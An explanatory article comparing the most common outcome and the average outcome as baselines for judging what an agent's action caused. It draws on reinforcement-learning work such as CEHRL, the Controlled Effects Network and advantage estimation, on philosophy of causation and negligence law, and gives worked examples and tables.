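# Choosing a normality baseline for counterfactual reasoning: mode versus expectation over alternative actions

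## What a normality baseline is and why a counterfactual judgement needs one

A normality baseline is the outcome that counts as normal in a situation. To judge what an action caused, we compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and we use the baseline as that second outcome. One proposal is to use the most common outcome among the actions the agent could have taken, and another is to use the average of those outcomes.

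An agent (a person, a robot or a game character) stands just to the right of a box. Stepping left pushes the box, while staying put or stepping right leaves it where it is. *Did I Do That?* (Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente, 2021) uses a scene like this to work out which changes in its surroundings a program should attribute to its own action. Theパper's field is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, but the same question applies to a person. The step left is the action, and the box's new position, or the distance it has moved, is the outcome. Where the box would have been after some other action is a counterfactual outcome. Nobody ever observes a counterfactual outcome, because only one action happens, so it has to be imagined or predicted with a model.

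The basic formula is a subtraction:

effect = actual outcome − baseline

If a box slides three metres when the agent steps left, and boxes normally stay still, the effect of the step is 3 − 0 = 3 metres. Corcoll and Vicente (2020), in *Disentangling Causal Effects for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same subtraction to everything that changes around the agent. Their total effect is the whole difference between the situations before and after the action, whatever caused that difference. They credit the agent only with the controlled effect, which is what remains after subtracting the baseline. Their test environment contains a demon that wanders on its own. If the demon would have taken the same step whatever the agent did, that step is in both the total effect and the baseline, so the subtraction removes it.

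So the arithmetic is easy, and the hard part is deciding what goes after the minus sign.

### Two comparisons that fail

A test that credits an action with an effect whenever any other action would have led to a different result is too broad. In symbols, the agent's action a affected the box if there is some action ã whose outcome differs from the outcome of a. If the agent stands still when stepping left would have moved the box, the test counts the box's staying put as the agent's effect, even though the agent never touched it. The test picks out everything the agent could have changed, which is a much larger set than what it did change. Corcoll and colleagues point out that a program rewarded on this test would collect a reward for almost every action in every situation.

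The other test compares the action with doing nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects, which aims to stop AI agents from making needless changes to their environment, often uses inaction as its baseline. This test gives the right answers for the box, three metres for pushing and zero for standing still.

A do-nothing baseline fails when doing nothing has consequences of its own. In another scene from Corcoll and colleagues, an agent stands near a bomb. It loses health if it stays or moves left, and keeps its health if it moves right. If it stays, the actual outcome and the do-nothing outcome are the same, so the difference is zero. By this baseline, the agent's choice had no effect on the injury, even though moving right would have prevented it. Corcoll and Vicente make the same point with an enemy advancing on an agent that does not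 move.

The same problem arises in research on side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) acknowledges that an agent measured against inaction pays no penalty for side effects that inaction would also have produced. A driver who does nothing on a bend leaves the road, so almost any damage short of a crash looks normal against that baseline. The paper suggests "following the road" as a better baseline, but notes that this is hard to define without referring to a particular task. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) treats it as a fundamental observation that inaction is not always a safe policy (a policy is the rule that gives an agent's probability of each action in each situation).

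"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous. *Low impact agency* (2023) distinguishes a world in which the agent never acted from one in which it stops acting from now on. If the agent is an hour into a drive, the car is still in the garage in the first world, but in the second it runs off the road. Doing nothing is another action with its own outcome, and it is a good baseline only when that outcome is the normal one.

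### What would have happened instead

Philosophers found the same gap in the clause "if the agent had not done it". David Lewis's 1973 theory, the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, starts from the idea that one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first. In *The Non-occurrence of Events*, McDonnell asks what it takes for an event not to occur. If Socrates had not drunk the hemlock, he would have lived, so the hemlock killed him. But he might have jumped off a cliff instead of drinking it. He would then have died anyway, and the hemlock no longer seems to be a cause of his death.

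Lewis's answer was to change as little as possible, with no cliff and no other departures from what actually happened. But the smallest change to the drinking is for Socrates to drink very slightly less hemlock, and that kills him too. So Lewis proposed that we imagine the event "completely and cleanly excised from history", with no near-copy left in its place. L. A. Paul and Ned Hall asked what this would leave behind, and sarcastically suggested "The Void?" A sudden hole in space where Socrates was sitting would have plenty of effects of its own. McDonnell avoids this problem by removing only the features of the event that matter in the context, so a person who did not throw a ball is still standing there. What that person does with their hands instead also depends on the context. This seems right, but it means that some fact about the context, rather than the word "not", determines the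 alternative.

Whether we judge that an action caused an outcome can depend on which alternative we compare it with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. She would have been fine if she had left the shop without the cake, but just as ill if she had paid for it. Some philosophers conclude that a causal claim always contains an implicit "rather than". On this view, stealing the cake rather than leaving without it caused her illness, but stealing it rather than buying it did not.

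Lawyers cannot leave the "rather than" open, because a case has to settle who is liable. Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, argues that courts already fill it in by comparing what the defendant did with the defendant acting lawfully. This narrows the alternatives, but sometimes more than one remains. Gilboa (2019), in *Multiple Reasonable Behaviors Cases*, studies negligence cases in which the defendant could have behaved reasonably in more than one way. The usual "but for" test (would the injury have happened but for the negligence?) can then give two contradictory answers.

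A calculation in Gilboa's notes shows how the choice of alternative can decide a negligence case. In it, an injury has happened whose chance would have been 0.6 under one reasonable course of conduct and 0.2 under another. Measured against the first, the negligence made a difference of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is too little to establish causation because civil courts generally require a probability above one half. Measured against the second, it made a difference of 0.8, which is enough. Gilboa suggests averaging the two alternatives, which gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and a finding against the defendant. Another of the article's solutions borrows from a maximum-likelihood rule by the legal scholar David Kaye and uses data on probabilities to define the alternative. In working on negligence, the lawyers arrived at something close to the choice between an average and a most likely case.

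### Two senses of "normal"

The proposed repair compares what happened with what would normally have happened. In a passage that Gilboa quotes, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a cause as "a difference from the normal course". This description fits how people ordinarily talk. They say that lightning caused a forest fire and don't mention the oxygen, which is always there.

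It also deals with the box. The box normally stays still, so pushing it has an effect and standing beside it has none. But "normal" is ambiguous, and *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) separates two senses. In the descriptive sense, also called statistical normality, something is normal if it is frequent or probable. In the prescriptive sense, something is normal if it conforms to a rule or standard, which may be moral, legal, an institution's policy, or a standard of proper function. For example, a heart that pumps badly is abnormal because it isn't working as hearts are supposed to, even though no wrongdoing is involved.

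Statistical and prescriptive normality can conflict. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) discusses an experiment about a philosophy department where administrative assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk and professors may not, but both groups regularly do. One morning an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has none left. Professors there normally take pens, so a statistical baseline already includes Smith taking one. Under a prescriptive baseline, Smith would have bought a pen elsewhere, and the receptionist would have had one to use. Participants rated their agreement with a causal claim from 1 to 7. The claim that Smith caused the problem averaged 5.2, and the same claim about the assistant averaged 2.8.

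People also take frequency into account. Hitchcock and Knobe describe a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a Mr Jones, killed by another driver on the way home from work. Participants who read that Jones had left early that day tended to complete "if only" by wishing he had left at the regular time. When the story had him taking an unusual scenic route, they wished he had taken the regular one. In both versions they replaced the unusual event with the usual one. Hitchcock and Knobe think people combine frequency and rules into a single overall sense of how normal something is. They consider this sensible because we are likely to meet frequent situations again and are generally trying to bring about situations in which nobody breaks a rule.

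If causation depends on norms, an event could be a cause for one person but not for another who holds different norms, which conflicts with the idea that causation is objective. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that what depends on what, and how, is objective. They see no harm in letting norms influence which event we later pick out as the cause of another, since this is a more specialised activity tied to questions of responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer doubt that any single, well-defined notion of normality could deliver clear verdicts, and they attribute its influence on our judgements to mental shortcuts that bias them. Even if they are right about causation itself, calculating a counterfactual difference still requires a baseline to subtract.

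### Working out the alternatives

Most of the literature uses causal models to work out the counterfactual outcomes before summarising them. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that give the value of each one in terms of others. In the standard example from Halpern and Hitchcock, L is 1 if lightning strikes, M is 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and F is 1 if the forest burns. If either is enough to start a fire, then F = max(L, M). To find out what would have happened without the match, one performs an intervention, which replaces the equation for M with M = 0 and leaves everything else unchanged. If lightning struck, L is still 1, so the forest still burns. If the wood were so wet that a fire needed both, the equation would be F = min(L, M), and the same intervention would give F = 0.

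An intervention changes the action without explaining why the arsonist held back. In the box example, it overrides the agent's choice and keeps the floor, the weight of the box and any draught exactly as they were. *WhatIf* (2026) applies this idea to robots that handle objects, evaluating each action the robot could have taken under the mass, friction, contacts and disturbances that actually occurred. The paper acknowledges that data on what happened can never reveal the individual effect of one action compared with another, so these counterfactual outcomes are only as reliable as the model.

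Halpern and Hitchcock keep the equations strictly separate from normality, and it helps to do the same here. The equations determine what would follow from each action, and we then use normality to interpret the results.

### The two baselines

Halpern and Hitchcock describe the statistical sense of "normal" as "the statistical mode or mean (or close to it)". They don't need to choose between the two for their purposes, but anyone computing a baseline does, because the mode and the mean can be far apart.

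Write A for the set of alternative actions, meaning those the agent could have taken in the situation, including the one it did take. Write Y(a′) for the outcome that would follow from an action a′ in that set, and p(a′) for the probability, or weight, given to that action. Then:

modal baseline = the most common value of Y(a′) over all a′ in A

expectation baseline = Σ p(a′) × Y(a′), summed over all a′ in A

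Corcoll and Vicente used the mode in 2020, and a year later Corcoll and colleagues used the average. In the box example, with three equally weighted actions, the push moves the box three metres and the other two don't move it. The mode, or most common outcome, is 0 metres, and the average is (3 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1 metre.

| Action taken | Box moves | Effect against the modal baseline (0 m) | Effect against the expectation baseline (1 m) |
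|---|---|---|---|
| Step left | 3 m | 3 m | 2 m |
| Stay | 0 m | 0 m | −1 m |
| Step right | 0 m | 0 m | −1 m |

An agent that leaves the box alone has no effect on it if the baseline is the mode, but has an effect of minus one metre if the baseline is the average, because the box moved one metre less than it does on average. None of the three actions would produce that average outcome.

The table depends on which alternatives are included and how their outcomes are summarised. If we add two more ways of pushing the box three metres, say with a foot and with a shoulder, the outcomes become 3, 3, 3, 0 and 0. The modal baseline rises from 0 to 3, so pushing now has no effect relative to it, while the equally weighted average rises only from 1 to 1.8. Once the alternatives are settled, we can summarise their outcomes by the mode or the average. We can also skip the summary and name a single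 default action in advance, as *Counterfactual harm* (2022) does in measuring harm.

The remaining decision is how to compare the summary with what happened. Both of the reinforcement-learning papers use subtraction because it keeps the size and direction of the change, while checking whether the two differ gives only a yes or a no. With subtraction, averaging the alternatives and then comparing gives the same result as comparing with each alternative and then averaging. The order matters when the comparison counts only losses, as measures of harm do.

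## The modal baseline: comparing with the most common outcome

Corcoll and Vicente used the modal baseline in CEHRL ("Causal Effects for Hierarchical RL"), a learning program designed for settings where rewards are rare. If a program receives a reward only after finding a ball, carrying it across a room and putting it in a chest, it can try random actions for a very long time without receiving one. CEHRL first learns to change things, such as its own position or what it is carrying, and then combines these changes to solve tasks. It therefore has to separate the changes it makes from those that would have happened anyway. Corcoll and Vicente (2022) later presented the method at a conference in *Disentangling Controlled Effects for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. The title of the 2020 version had "causal" instead of "controlled".

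### How CEHRL computes the baseline

The program receives the state of its environment as a list of whole numbers, including the agent's coordinates, the direction it faces and the coordinates of every other object. If action a turns state s into state s′, the total effect is the difference between the two lists, entry by entry:

e_t(s, a) = s′ − s

Corcoll and Vicente train a neural network on records of past states, actions and next states, and the network learns to predict the total effect of every available action. Its outputs are decimals such as 0.97 or 1.02, which are almost never exactly equal, so the program rounds them to the nearest whole number. It then finds the most common result across all the actions, counting each action once, and compares the action taken with that:

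e_c(s, a) = [ e_t(s, a) ≠ mode of e_t(s, a′) over all a′ in A ]

In the 2020 equation, the controlled effect e_c is a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 wherever the action's outcome differs from the baseline. Subtracting the mode would give nonzero numbers in the same places, and would also show the size and direction of each change, which Corcoll and Vicente chose to ignore. They do subtract a baseline when they measure an action's effect on reward, but that baseline is an average.

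The modal baseline has been described as "the most common world among every possible world". The argument for it is mainly an argument against using inaction as the baseline. If a bullet is flying towards the agent and it does nothing, it dies. Suppose the agent can stay, step left or step right, and either step avoids the bullet. Survival is the most common outcome, so the death counts as an effect of staying. This is the right answer, but the argument doesn't justify using the mode rather than some other summary of the alternatives.

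The form of the equation suggests a reason, since a check for exact equality only works if real outcomes can match the baseline. In the box example, no action produced the average movement of one metre, so this check would credit the agent with an effect on the box even when the box did not move. The mode of a single variable is always a value that at least one action produces. *The Modal Age of Statistics* (Chacón, 2018) gives a similar example from basketball. Across 128,065 shots in the 2014–15 NBA season, the average distance to the basket was 13.57 feet, but players shoot from there relatively rarely. The most common distance, about 24.5 feet, is just outside the three-point line and better represents a normal shot.

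But the answer in the bullet example depends on how many actions are dangerous. In the bomb scene from Corcoll and colleagues, two of the three actions reduce the agent's health, so injury is the most common outcome. An agent that stays and gets hurt therefore has no effect on its health relative to the modal baseline, which is the same wrong answer as with the do-nothing baseline. The modal baseline attributes an avoidable injury to the agent only if most of the actions would have avoided it.

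### A demon and a ball

Suppose the agent is facing a ball on the next square, and a demon elsewhere in the room is about to step one square to the left. The table shows how each of the agent's five actions would change three of the variables.

| Action | Demon's horizontal position | Agent's direction | Balls carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Turn right | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Step forward (ball in the way) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
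| Pick up | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Put down (hands empty) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Most common value** | **−1** | **0** | **0** |

If the agent picks up the ball, the total effect is (−1, 0, 1). Subtracting the baseline (−1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 0, 1), so the agent gets credit for picking up the ball but not for the demon's step. That step cancels because it appears in every row, whereas only one action in five picks up the ball. An agent that tries to step forward and fails is credited with no effect, (0, 0, 0).

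The demon's movement cancels out only because the demon ignores the agent. If it reacted to a left turn by stepping right, its position would change by +1 in the first row, and that movement would count as an effect of the turn. This seems reasonable, since the agent provoked the movement.

The equation covers a single time step. When an agent pushes a ball and the ball keeps rolling, Corcoll and Vicente count only the first movement as the agent's effect. From the second step onwards, the ball rolls whatever the agent does, so its movement is part of the baseline. Counting the ball's final position as the agent's effect would require comparing longer stretches of time.

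### The experiments

CEHRL uses controlled effects as goals. One component learns which effects tend to occur, another picks an effect to aim for, and a third learns which actions bring it about, with a limit of 50 actions per attempt. Corcoll and Vicente tested the program in a small grid world containing a ball, a chest, a target square and a demon. There were three tasks of increasing difficulty:

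- T: go to the target square.
- BT: go to the target square while carrying the ball.
- CBT: pick up the ball, put it in the chest and then go to the target square.

The experiments compared CEHRL with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that learns the value of each individual action in each situation. They repeated the tasks three times with different random seeds. CEHRL reached a high reward on every task after 30 minutes of training. The DQN needed five hours to learn T and BT, and never learned CBT.

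However, CEHRL had already spent six hours learning to produce effects before the tasks began: three hours for basic ones such as moving, five for simple combinations and six for complex ones. With another 30 minutes per task, it took seven hours in total for T and BT, compared with five for the DQN. The preparation benefits the third task and any later task that can reuse the same effects. CEHRL also fell short of the best possible reward, because Corcoll and Vicente didn't adjust the component that turns effects into actions for each task.

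A separate test of exploration compared choosing effects at random for 500,000 steps with choosing actions at random. Choosing effects at random produced the simple and complex changes almost three times as often. Neither method learned during this test, but the program choosing effects again used components trained in advance.

The experiment most relevant to the baseline compared controlled effects with total effects as goals for an agent learning to pick up a ball. The agent shared a room with one, two or three demons, which stood still, moved along a horizontal line or moved in a circle. The total effects were reduced to ones and zeros to make the comparison fairer. Corcoll and Vicente counted how many actions the agent took to pick up the ball.

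When the demons stood still, the agent learned more efficiently from total effects, because it didn't have to train a prediction network that was imperfect anyway. When the demons moved, controlled effects worked better. With two or three moving demons, the agent using total effects never learned to pick up the ball, while the agent using controlled effects performed about equally well regardless of the number of demons. It made little difference whether the demons moved in a line or in a circle.

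The number of demons mattered because, in terms of total effects, "pick up the ball while the demon moves" and "pick up the ball while the demon stays put" are separate goals. If each demon can either move or stay put on a given step, three demons turn one goal into 2³ = 8. With controlled effects, all eight count as the same goal of picking up the ball.

This is good evidence that removing background changes helps a program learn, but not evidence for the mode in particular, because none of the experiments compared it with another baseline. If the demons move the same way whatever the agent does, subtracting the do-nothing outcome, the average outcome or the outcome of any single alternative would remove their movement just as well. Testing the mode would require scenes like the one with the bomb, where the alternatives lead to different results and the baselines differ.

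### Ties and sudden jumps

Some sets of outcomes have no single most common member. Suppose an agent has two actions, one that turns on a lamp and one that leaves it off. Each outcome occurs once, so the equation doesn't determine a baseline. A program still has to return one, so its tie-breaking rule determines what the agent is judged to have caused. If the rule is to take the smallest number, a tie between losing a unit of health (−1) and losing none (0) means the loss is treated as normal. Chacón raises the same problem for a uniform distribution, in which every value is equally likely.

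When two outcomes are almost equally common, one wrong prediction can change the modal baseline abruptly. Suppose there are 101 actions, of which 51 leave a box where it is and 50 move it three metres. The modal baseline is 0. If the network wrongly predicts that one of the 51 moves the box three metres, the baseline jumps to three metres. The 50 actions that really move the box then count as having no effect on it, while the 50 that are correctly predicted to leave it in place count as having an effect.

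### Outcomes that are not whole numbers

The mode works well in the grid world because everything there has whole-number coordinates. Positions, temperatures and amounts of money usually vary more finely. As Chacón points out, when measurements come from a continuous range, all the observed values are different with probability one, so looking for the most frequent value makes little sense. Rounding makes some values equal, but the most frequent value then depends on how coarsely we round.

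Suppose five actions would move a box by 0.02, 0.04, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 metres:

| Rounded to the nearest | Outcomes | Modal baseline | Effect of the action that moves the box 2.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metre | 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 | 2 m | 0 m |
| Half metre | 0, 0, 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0 m | 2 m |
| Centimetre | 0.02, 0.04, 1.60, 2.00, 2.40 | none (five-way tie) | undefined |

The box and the actions are the same in each row. Someone who cares about differences of a metre would say the box normally moves two metres, and someone who cares about half metres would say it normally doesn't move. Either answer might be sensible for a given purpose, but whoever computes the mode must first choose the rounding to suit that purpose.

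Statisticians can avoid fixed rounding by finding the interval of a given length that contains the most observations, or by drawing a smooth curve through the data and finding its peak. These methods also require choosing a width, and they need a lot of data, while an agent choosing among five actions has only five outcomes. According to Chacón's survey, the error of the standard smooth-curve estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/7) under ordinary assumptions, where n is the number of observations. Halving the error therefore takes about eleven times as much data, compared with four times as much for an average.

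Training a network to output the mode directly doesn't solve the problem either. A network learns by minimising a loss, which measures how bad its predictions are, and the choice of loss determines which summary of the outcomes it learns to predict. Squared error gives the mean. For discrete outcomes, a loss of 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one gives the mode. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) prove in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that no loss function gives the mode for continuous outcomes in general, even if the distribution is smooth and has only one peak.

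Their proof relies on how the mode can jump when a distribution barely changes. Two distributions can be almost flat over the same interval, each with a slight bump in a different place. As the bumps shrink, the distributions become practically identical, but their modes stay just as far apart. However small the bumps were, a suitable loss would have to be lower on average for each distribution's own mode than for the other's. In the limit it would have to score both predictions equally, and Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler build on this to show that such a loss could not distinguish between any two predictions.

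### Random environments

CEHRL trains its network with squared error, so when the same action can have several outcomes, the network learns their average. Suppose the demon steps left or right with equal probability. The network predicts a movement of 0, which never happens, and the baseline is also 0. Comparing the demon's actual step with this baseline makes the step look as if the agent caused it.

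Putting the network's prediction on both sides of the equation removes the demon but causes a different mistake. If a grab succeeds 40 per cent of the time, the network predicts that the agent will hold 0.4 of a ball, which rounds to 0. The agent then gets no credit even when the grab succeeds. If the success rate is 60 per cent, the prediction rounds to 1 and the agent gets credit even when it fails.

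A better model could learn the probability of every outcome and use the most probable one as the baseline, but this would still leave an error. If the demon's most probable step has probability q, the demon does something else with probability 1 − q, and its movement then wrongly counts as the agent's effect. For a demon that goes left or right with equal probability, this happens half the time.

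The demon's movement cancels out completely only if we assume, as *WhatIf* does, that the demon would have taken the same step under every alternative action as it actually took. This requires a model that can infer from what happened how the chance events turned out, which a network that predicts averages can't do. In 2021, Corcoll and colleagues instead averaged over random outcomes as well as over actions.

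### The most likely action and the most likely outcome

The modal baseline is the most probable outcome. To find it, we add up the probabilities of all the actions that lead to each outcome and choose the outcome with the highest total. "What would normally have happened" could also mean the outcome of the agent's most probable action, which can differ from the modal baseline.

Suppose a commuter drives to work with probability 0.4, arriving at 8:30, and takes each of two train lines with probability 0.3, arriving at 9:00 on either. Driving is the most likely action, but 9:00 is the most likely arrival time, with a probability of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. One day the commuter cycles for the first time and arrives at 9:00. Cycling made the commuter arrive half an hour later compared with the outcome of the most likely action, but it made no difference compared with the most likely outcome.

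The answer based on the most likely action also depends on how we describe the actions. If we treat the two lines as a single action, "taking the train", it has a probability of 0.6 and becomes the most likely action, so both methods give 9:00. Merging the lines doesn't change the probabilities of the arrival times, which favours using the most likely outcome when only the arrival time matters. But if someone asks what the commuter would have done instead of cycling, the natural answer is still a particular journey.

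CEHRL avoids the question by counting every action once, so no action is more likely than another.

### Combining variables into an impossible world

A state contains many variables, so its mode could be either the complete state that occurs most often or the combination of each variable's most common value. The phrase "most common world" suggests complete states, but the comparison in CEHRL's equation works entry by entry. In the table with the demon and the ball, both methods give (−1, 0, 0).

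When the agent is already holding the ball and the square in front of it is empty, its five actions lead to five different states. Turning left, turning right, stepping forward and putting down the ball each change something different, and trying to pick up another ball changes nothing. Each state occurs once, so no complete state is the most common. Taking the most common value of each variable separately works much better. Most actions leave the agent's position unchanged, most leave its direction unchanged and most leave the ball in its hands, so the baseline is that nothing changes.

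But the separate values need not fit together. Imagine three lamps and three switches, each of which turns on two of the lamps. If 1 means that a lamp goes on, the outcomes are:

- Switch A: (1, 1, 0)
- Switch B: (1, 0, 1)
- Switch C: (0, 1, 1)

Each lamp comes on with two of the three switches, so its most common value is 1. The combined baseline is therefore (1, 1, 1), although no switch turns on all three lamps. If the agent presses switch A, which turns on the first two lamps, subtracting this baseline gives (0, 0, −1). The agent gets no credit for those two lamps, and its only effect is that the third lamp stayed dark.

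The same thing happens in referendums. Suppose three voters decide on three propositions, and each votes for a different two. Every proposition passes by two votes to one, but nobody voted for all three. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that the combination that wins proposition by proposition can be the one with the fewest votes. It includes a real case from California in which no voter was on the winning side of every proposition.

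An impossible baseline can still give a sensible answer. If an agent can walk into one of three rooms, and a separate variable for each room records whether the agent is there, the most common value of every variable is 0. The baseline then has the agent in no room, so being in whichever room it enters counts as its effect. With the lamps, however, the impossible baseline hides what the agent did. The most common complete state can't replace it there, because the three switches lead to three equally common states.

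### The authors' reservations

Corcoll and Vicente acknowledge that a program can't observe all the worlds in their equation and has to rely on an approximation. They also say that separating controlled effects from the rest takes extra resources, so it has to bring a benefit. A year later, Corcoll and colleagues called their own average-based measure "far from ideal". They think that what people consider normal depends on context, and that a program should learn it instead of applying a fixed function. This criticism applies equally to the mode, which is also a fixed function.

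## The expectation baseline: comparing with the average outcome

Reinforcement learning used an expectation baseline long before anyone connected it with normality. It is the second term of the advantage function, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's average in the same situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Both terms describe the return, the total reward an agent collects from a given moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards. V(s) is the expected return if the agent also follows its policy when choosing the action in s, so it equals the average of Q(s, a) over the possible actions, weighted by the probability that the agent takes each one.

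*Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which an agent goes up or down at every step. Going up earns 1 point, going down earns 0, and neither choice affects later steps. Suppose the game lasts ten steps, all points count equally, and the agent goes up half the time. It can expect 4.5 points from the last nine steps, so at the first step Q(up) = 5.5, Q(down) = 4.5 and V = 5. The advantage is 0.5 for going up and −0.5 for going down.

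Now suppose the agent learns to go up 90 per cent of the time on the last nine steps, making them worth 8.1 points. Q(up) rises to 9.1, Q(down) to 8.1 and V to 8.6, but the advantages at the first step are still 0.5 and −0.5. The later points are included in both Q and V, so subtracting V from Q removes them.

### The advantage as a causal effect

Pan and colleagues start from a standard definition in statistics, where the effect of a treatment is the difference between its outcome and the outcome of another treatment. An agent usually has more than two actions, so it is unclear which one to use for comparison. They follow Halpern and Hitchcock in comparing with what would normally have happened, and define the effect of an action on any quantity X as:

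E[X | s, a] − E[X | s]

Here E stands for the expected value. If X is the return, the formula becomes the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). In the same year, Corcoll and colleagues also interpreted V(s) as the return that would normally follow, which makes the advantage the action's causal effect on the return. Neither paper explains why "normally" should mean the average rather than the most common outcome, although Halpern and Hitchcock had allowed both.

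The causal reading also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant about its situation, which is why Pan and colleagues don't need interventions. If something hidden influenced both the agent's choice and the outcome, the difference between the two expected values could reflect that hidden factor instead of the action.

An agent's advantages always average to zero under its own policy. In the game, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0. An action can only be better than average if another is worse. This is why standing beside the box had an effect of minus one metre in the earlier example. Pan and colleagues use this property to learn advantages from the returns of whole games, without first learning Q or V.

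Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, add a term for chance. They imagine two people who buy lottery tickets and choose their own numbers, and one of them wins a million dollars. If the draw is fair and there are a million tickets, each ticket is worth one dollar on average, whatever its numbers. The winner's return then splits into three parts:

1,000,000 (return) = 1 (average) + 0 (effect of the choice) + 999,999 (luck)

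Pan and Schölkopf calculate luck by treating nature as a second player and comparing its "action" with the average over the actions it could have taken. A lottery winner's choice of numbers gets no credit, because every other choice had the same expected return. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) extends the method to agents that see only part of their situation. On 47 Atari games, the extended method performed about as well as Rainbow, an established learning algorithm, while using a tenth of the data.

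### From returns to images

Corcoll and colleagues wanted to apply the same subtraction to everything an agent can see. Their program is called the Controlled Effects Network (CEN). It calculates the total effect as the difference between two consecutive images, pixel by pixel, and subtracts the average:

controlled effect = total effect − average total effect over all actions and random outcomes

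Suppose one of five actions pushes a box onto an empty square, which changes a pixel there from 0 to 1. If all five actions have equal weight, the average change is 0.2. The push therefore has a controlled effect of 0.8 on that pixel, and each of the other actions has an effect of −0.2.

A program usually can't try every action in the same situation, so CEN has to estimate the average. It compresses the current image into a short list of numbers and passes them to two branches of a neural network. The normal branch receives only these numbers, while the controlled branch also receives the action. A decoder turns each branch's output into an image of predicted changes, and the sum of the two images is the predicted total effect.

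The network's loss has two parts:

L = MSE(controlled + normal, total effect) + α × MSE(normal, total effect)

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between predicted and actual values. The first part rewards the two branches for predicting the total effect together, and the second rewards the normal branch for predicting as much of that effect as possible alone.

The normal branch isn't given the agent's action, so it has to make one prediction for all possible actions. Suppose three actions move a box 3, 0 and 0 metres. Predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of (9 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 3, and predicting 3 gives 6. Predicting the average, 1, gives (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2, which is the lowest possible. In general, for a prediction n, the sum of (eᵢ − n)² over the outcomes eᵢ is smallest when the differences eᵢ − n add up to zero, which happens when n is the mean of the outcomes.

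The controlled branch then learns to predict the difference between this average and the result of the particular action. *Motivating Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control their Environment* (Mohamed, 2022), a thesis by one of CEN's inventors, describes the normal branch slightly differently, saying that it should predict no movement when only one action in five moves the box. That prediction is the mode, whereas squared error leads the branch to predict the average, which is a fifth of the movement.

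The parameter α weights the second part. If α were zero, the controlled branch could predict everything by itself and the normal branch could output nothing. For a perfect network in a predictable environment, any positive α would give the same result, because the controlled branch could correct whatever the normal branch predicted. Real networks make mistakes, so the size of α matters. Corcoll and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 20 in one of their environments and chose 0.01. Larger values made no difference when the agent had changed something, but made CEN less accurate when the agent had changed nothing. They suspect that the normal branch was predicting too much of what the agent might do, which the controlled branch then had to cancel.

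CEN also handles random movement better than its equation suggests. The equation would attribute a spider's random step to the agent, as in the earlier demon example. But the network's controlled branch can't predict the step any better than the normal branch can, so it learns to add nothing.

### Testing CEN

Corcoll and colleagues tested CEN in four environments. In Spiders, the agent shares a small arena with a randomly moving spider. In Clusters, it pushes coloured boxes to matching blocks, and in Lights, it presses buttons that turn on distant lights. The fourth is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a skull moves independently of the agent. CEN learned from 500,000 examples of random actions.

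They compared it with two models that learn by predicting which action the agent took. The Attentive Dynamics Model (ADM) looks for the parts of an image that reveal the action, and an inverse model predicts the action from the images before and after it. Detecting a box does little to help such models, because the agent's own movement is usually enough to identify the action.

In one test, each model selected the pixels it identified as controlled by the agent, and a classifier used the changes in those pixels to detect how each object had changed. In another, the classifier used the model's latent representation. The F1 score combines the share of the classifier's detections that were correct with the share of real changes it found, and a perfect score is 1. A lower score is better for the spider and the skull because the agent doesn't control them.

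| Environment and object | CEN, pixels | ADM, pixels | CEN, latent | Inverse model, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders: agent | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Spiders: spider (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Clusters: agent | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Clusters: box | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Lights: agent | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Lights: button | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
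| Lights: light | 0.93 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Montezuma's Revenge: agent | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Montezuma's Revenge: skull (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

CEN identified the objects under the agent's control much better than ADM did, even though ADM predicted the action correctly about 88 per cent of the time. The pixel scores in Clusters are uncertain by about ±0.4 across three training runs. The skull has a high latent score because it stops moving only when the agent dies, and the agent's position indicates when that happens. Without those moments, the score falls to about 0.35 for both models.

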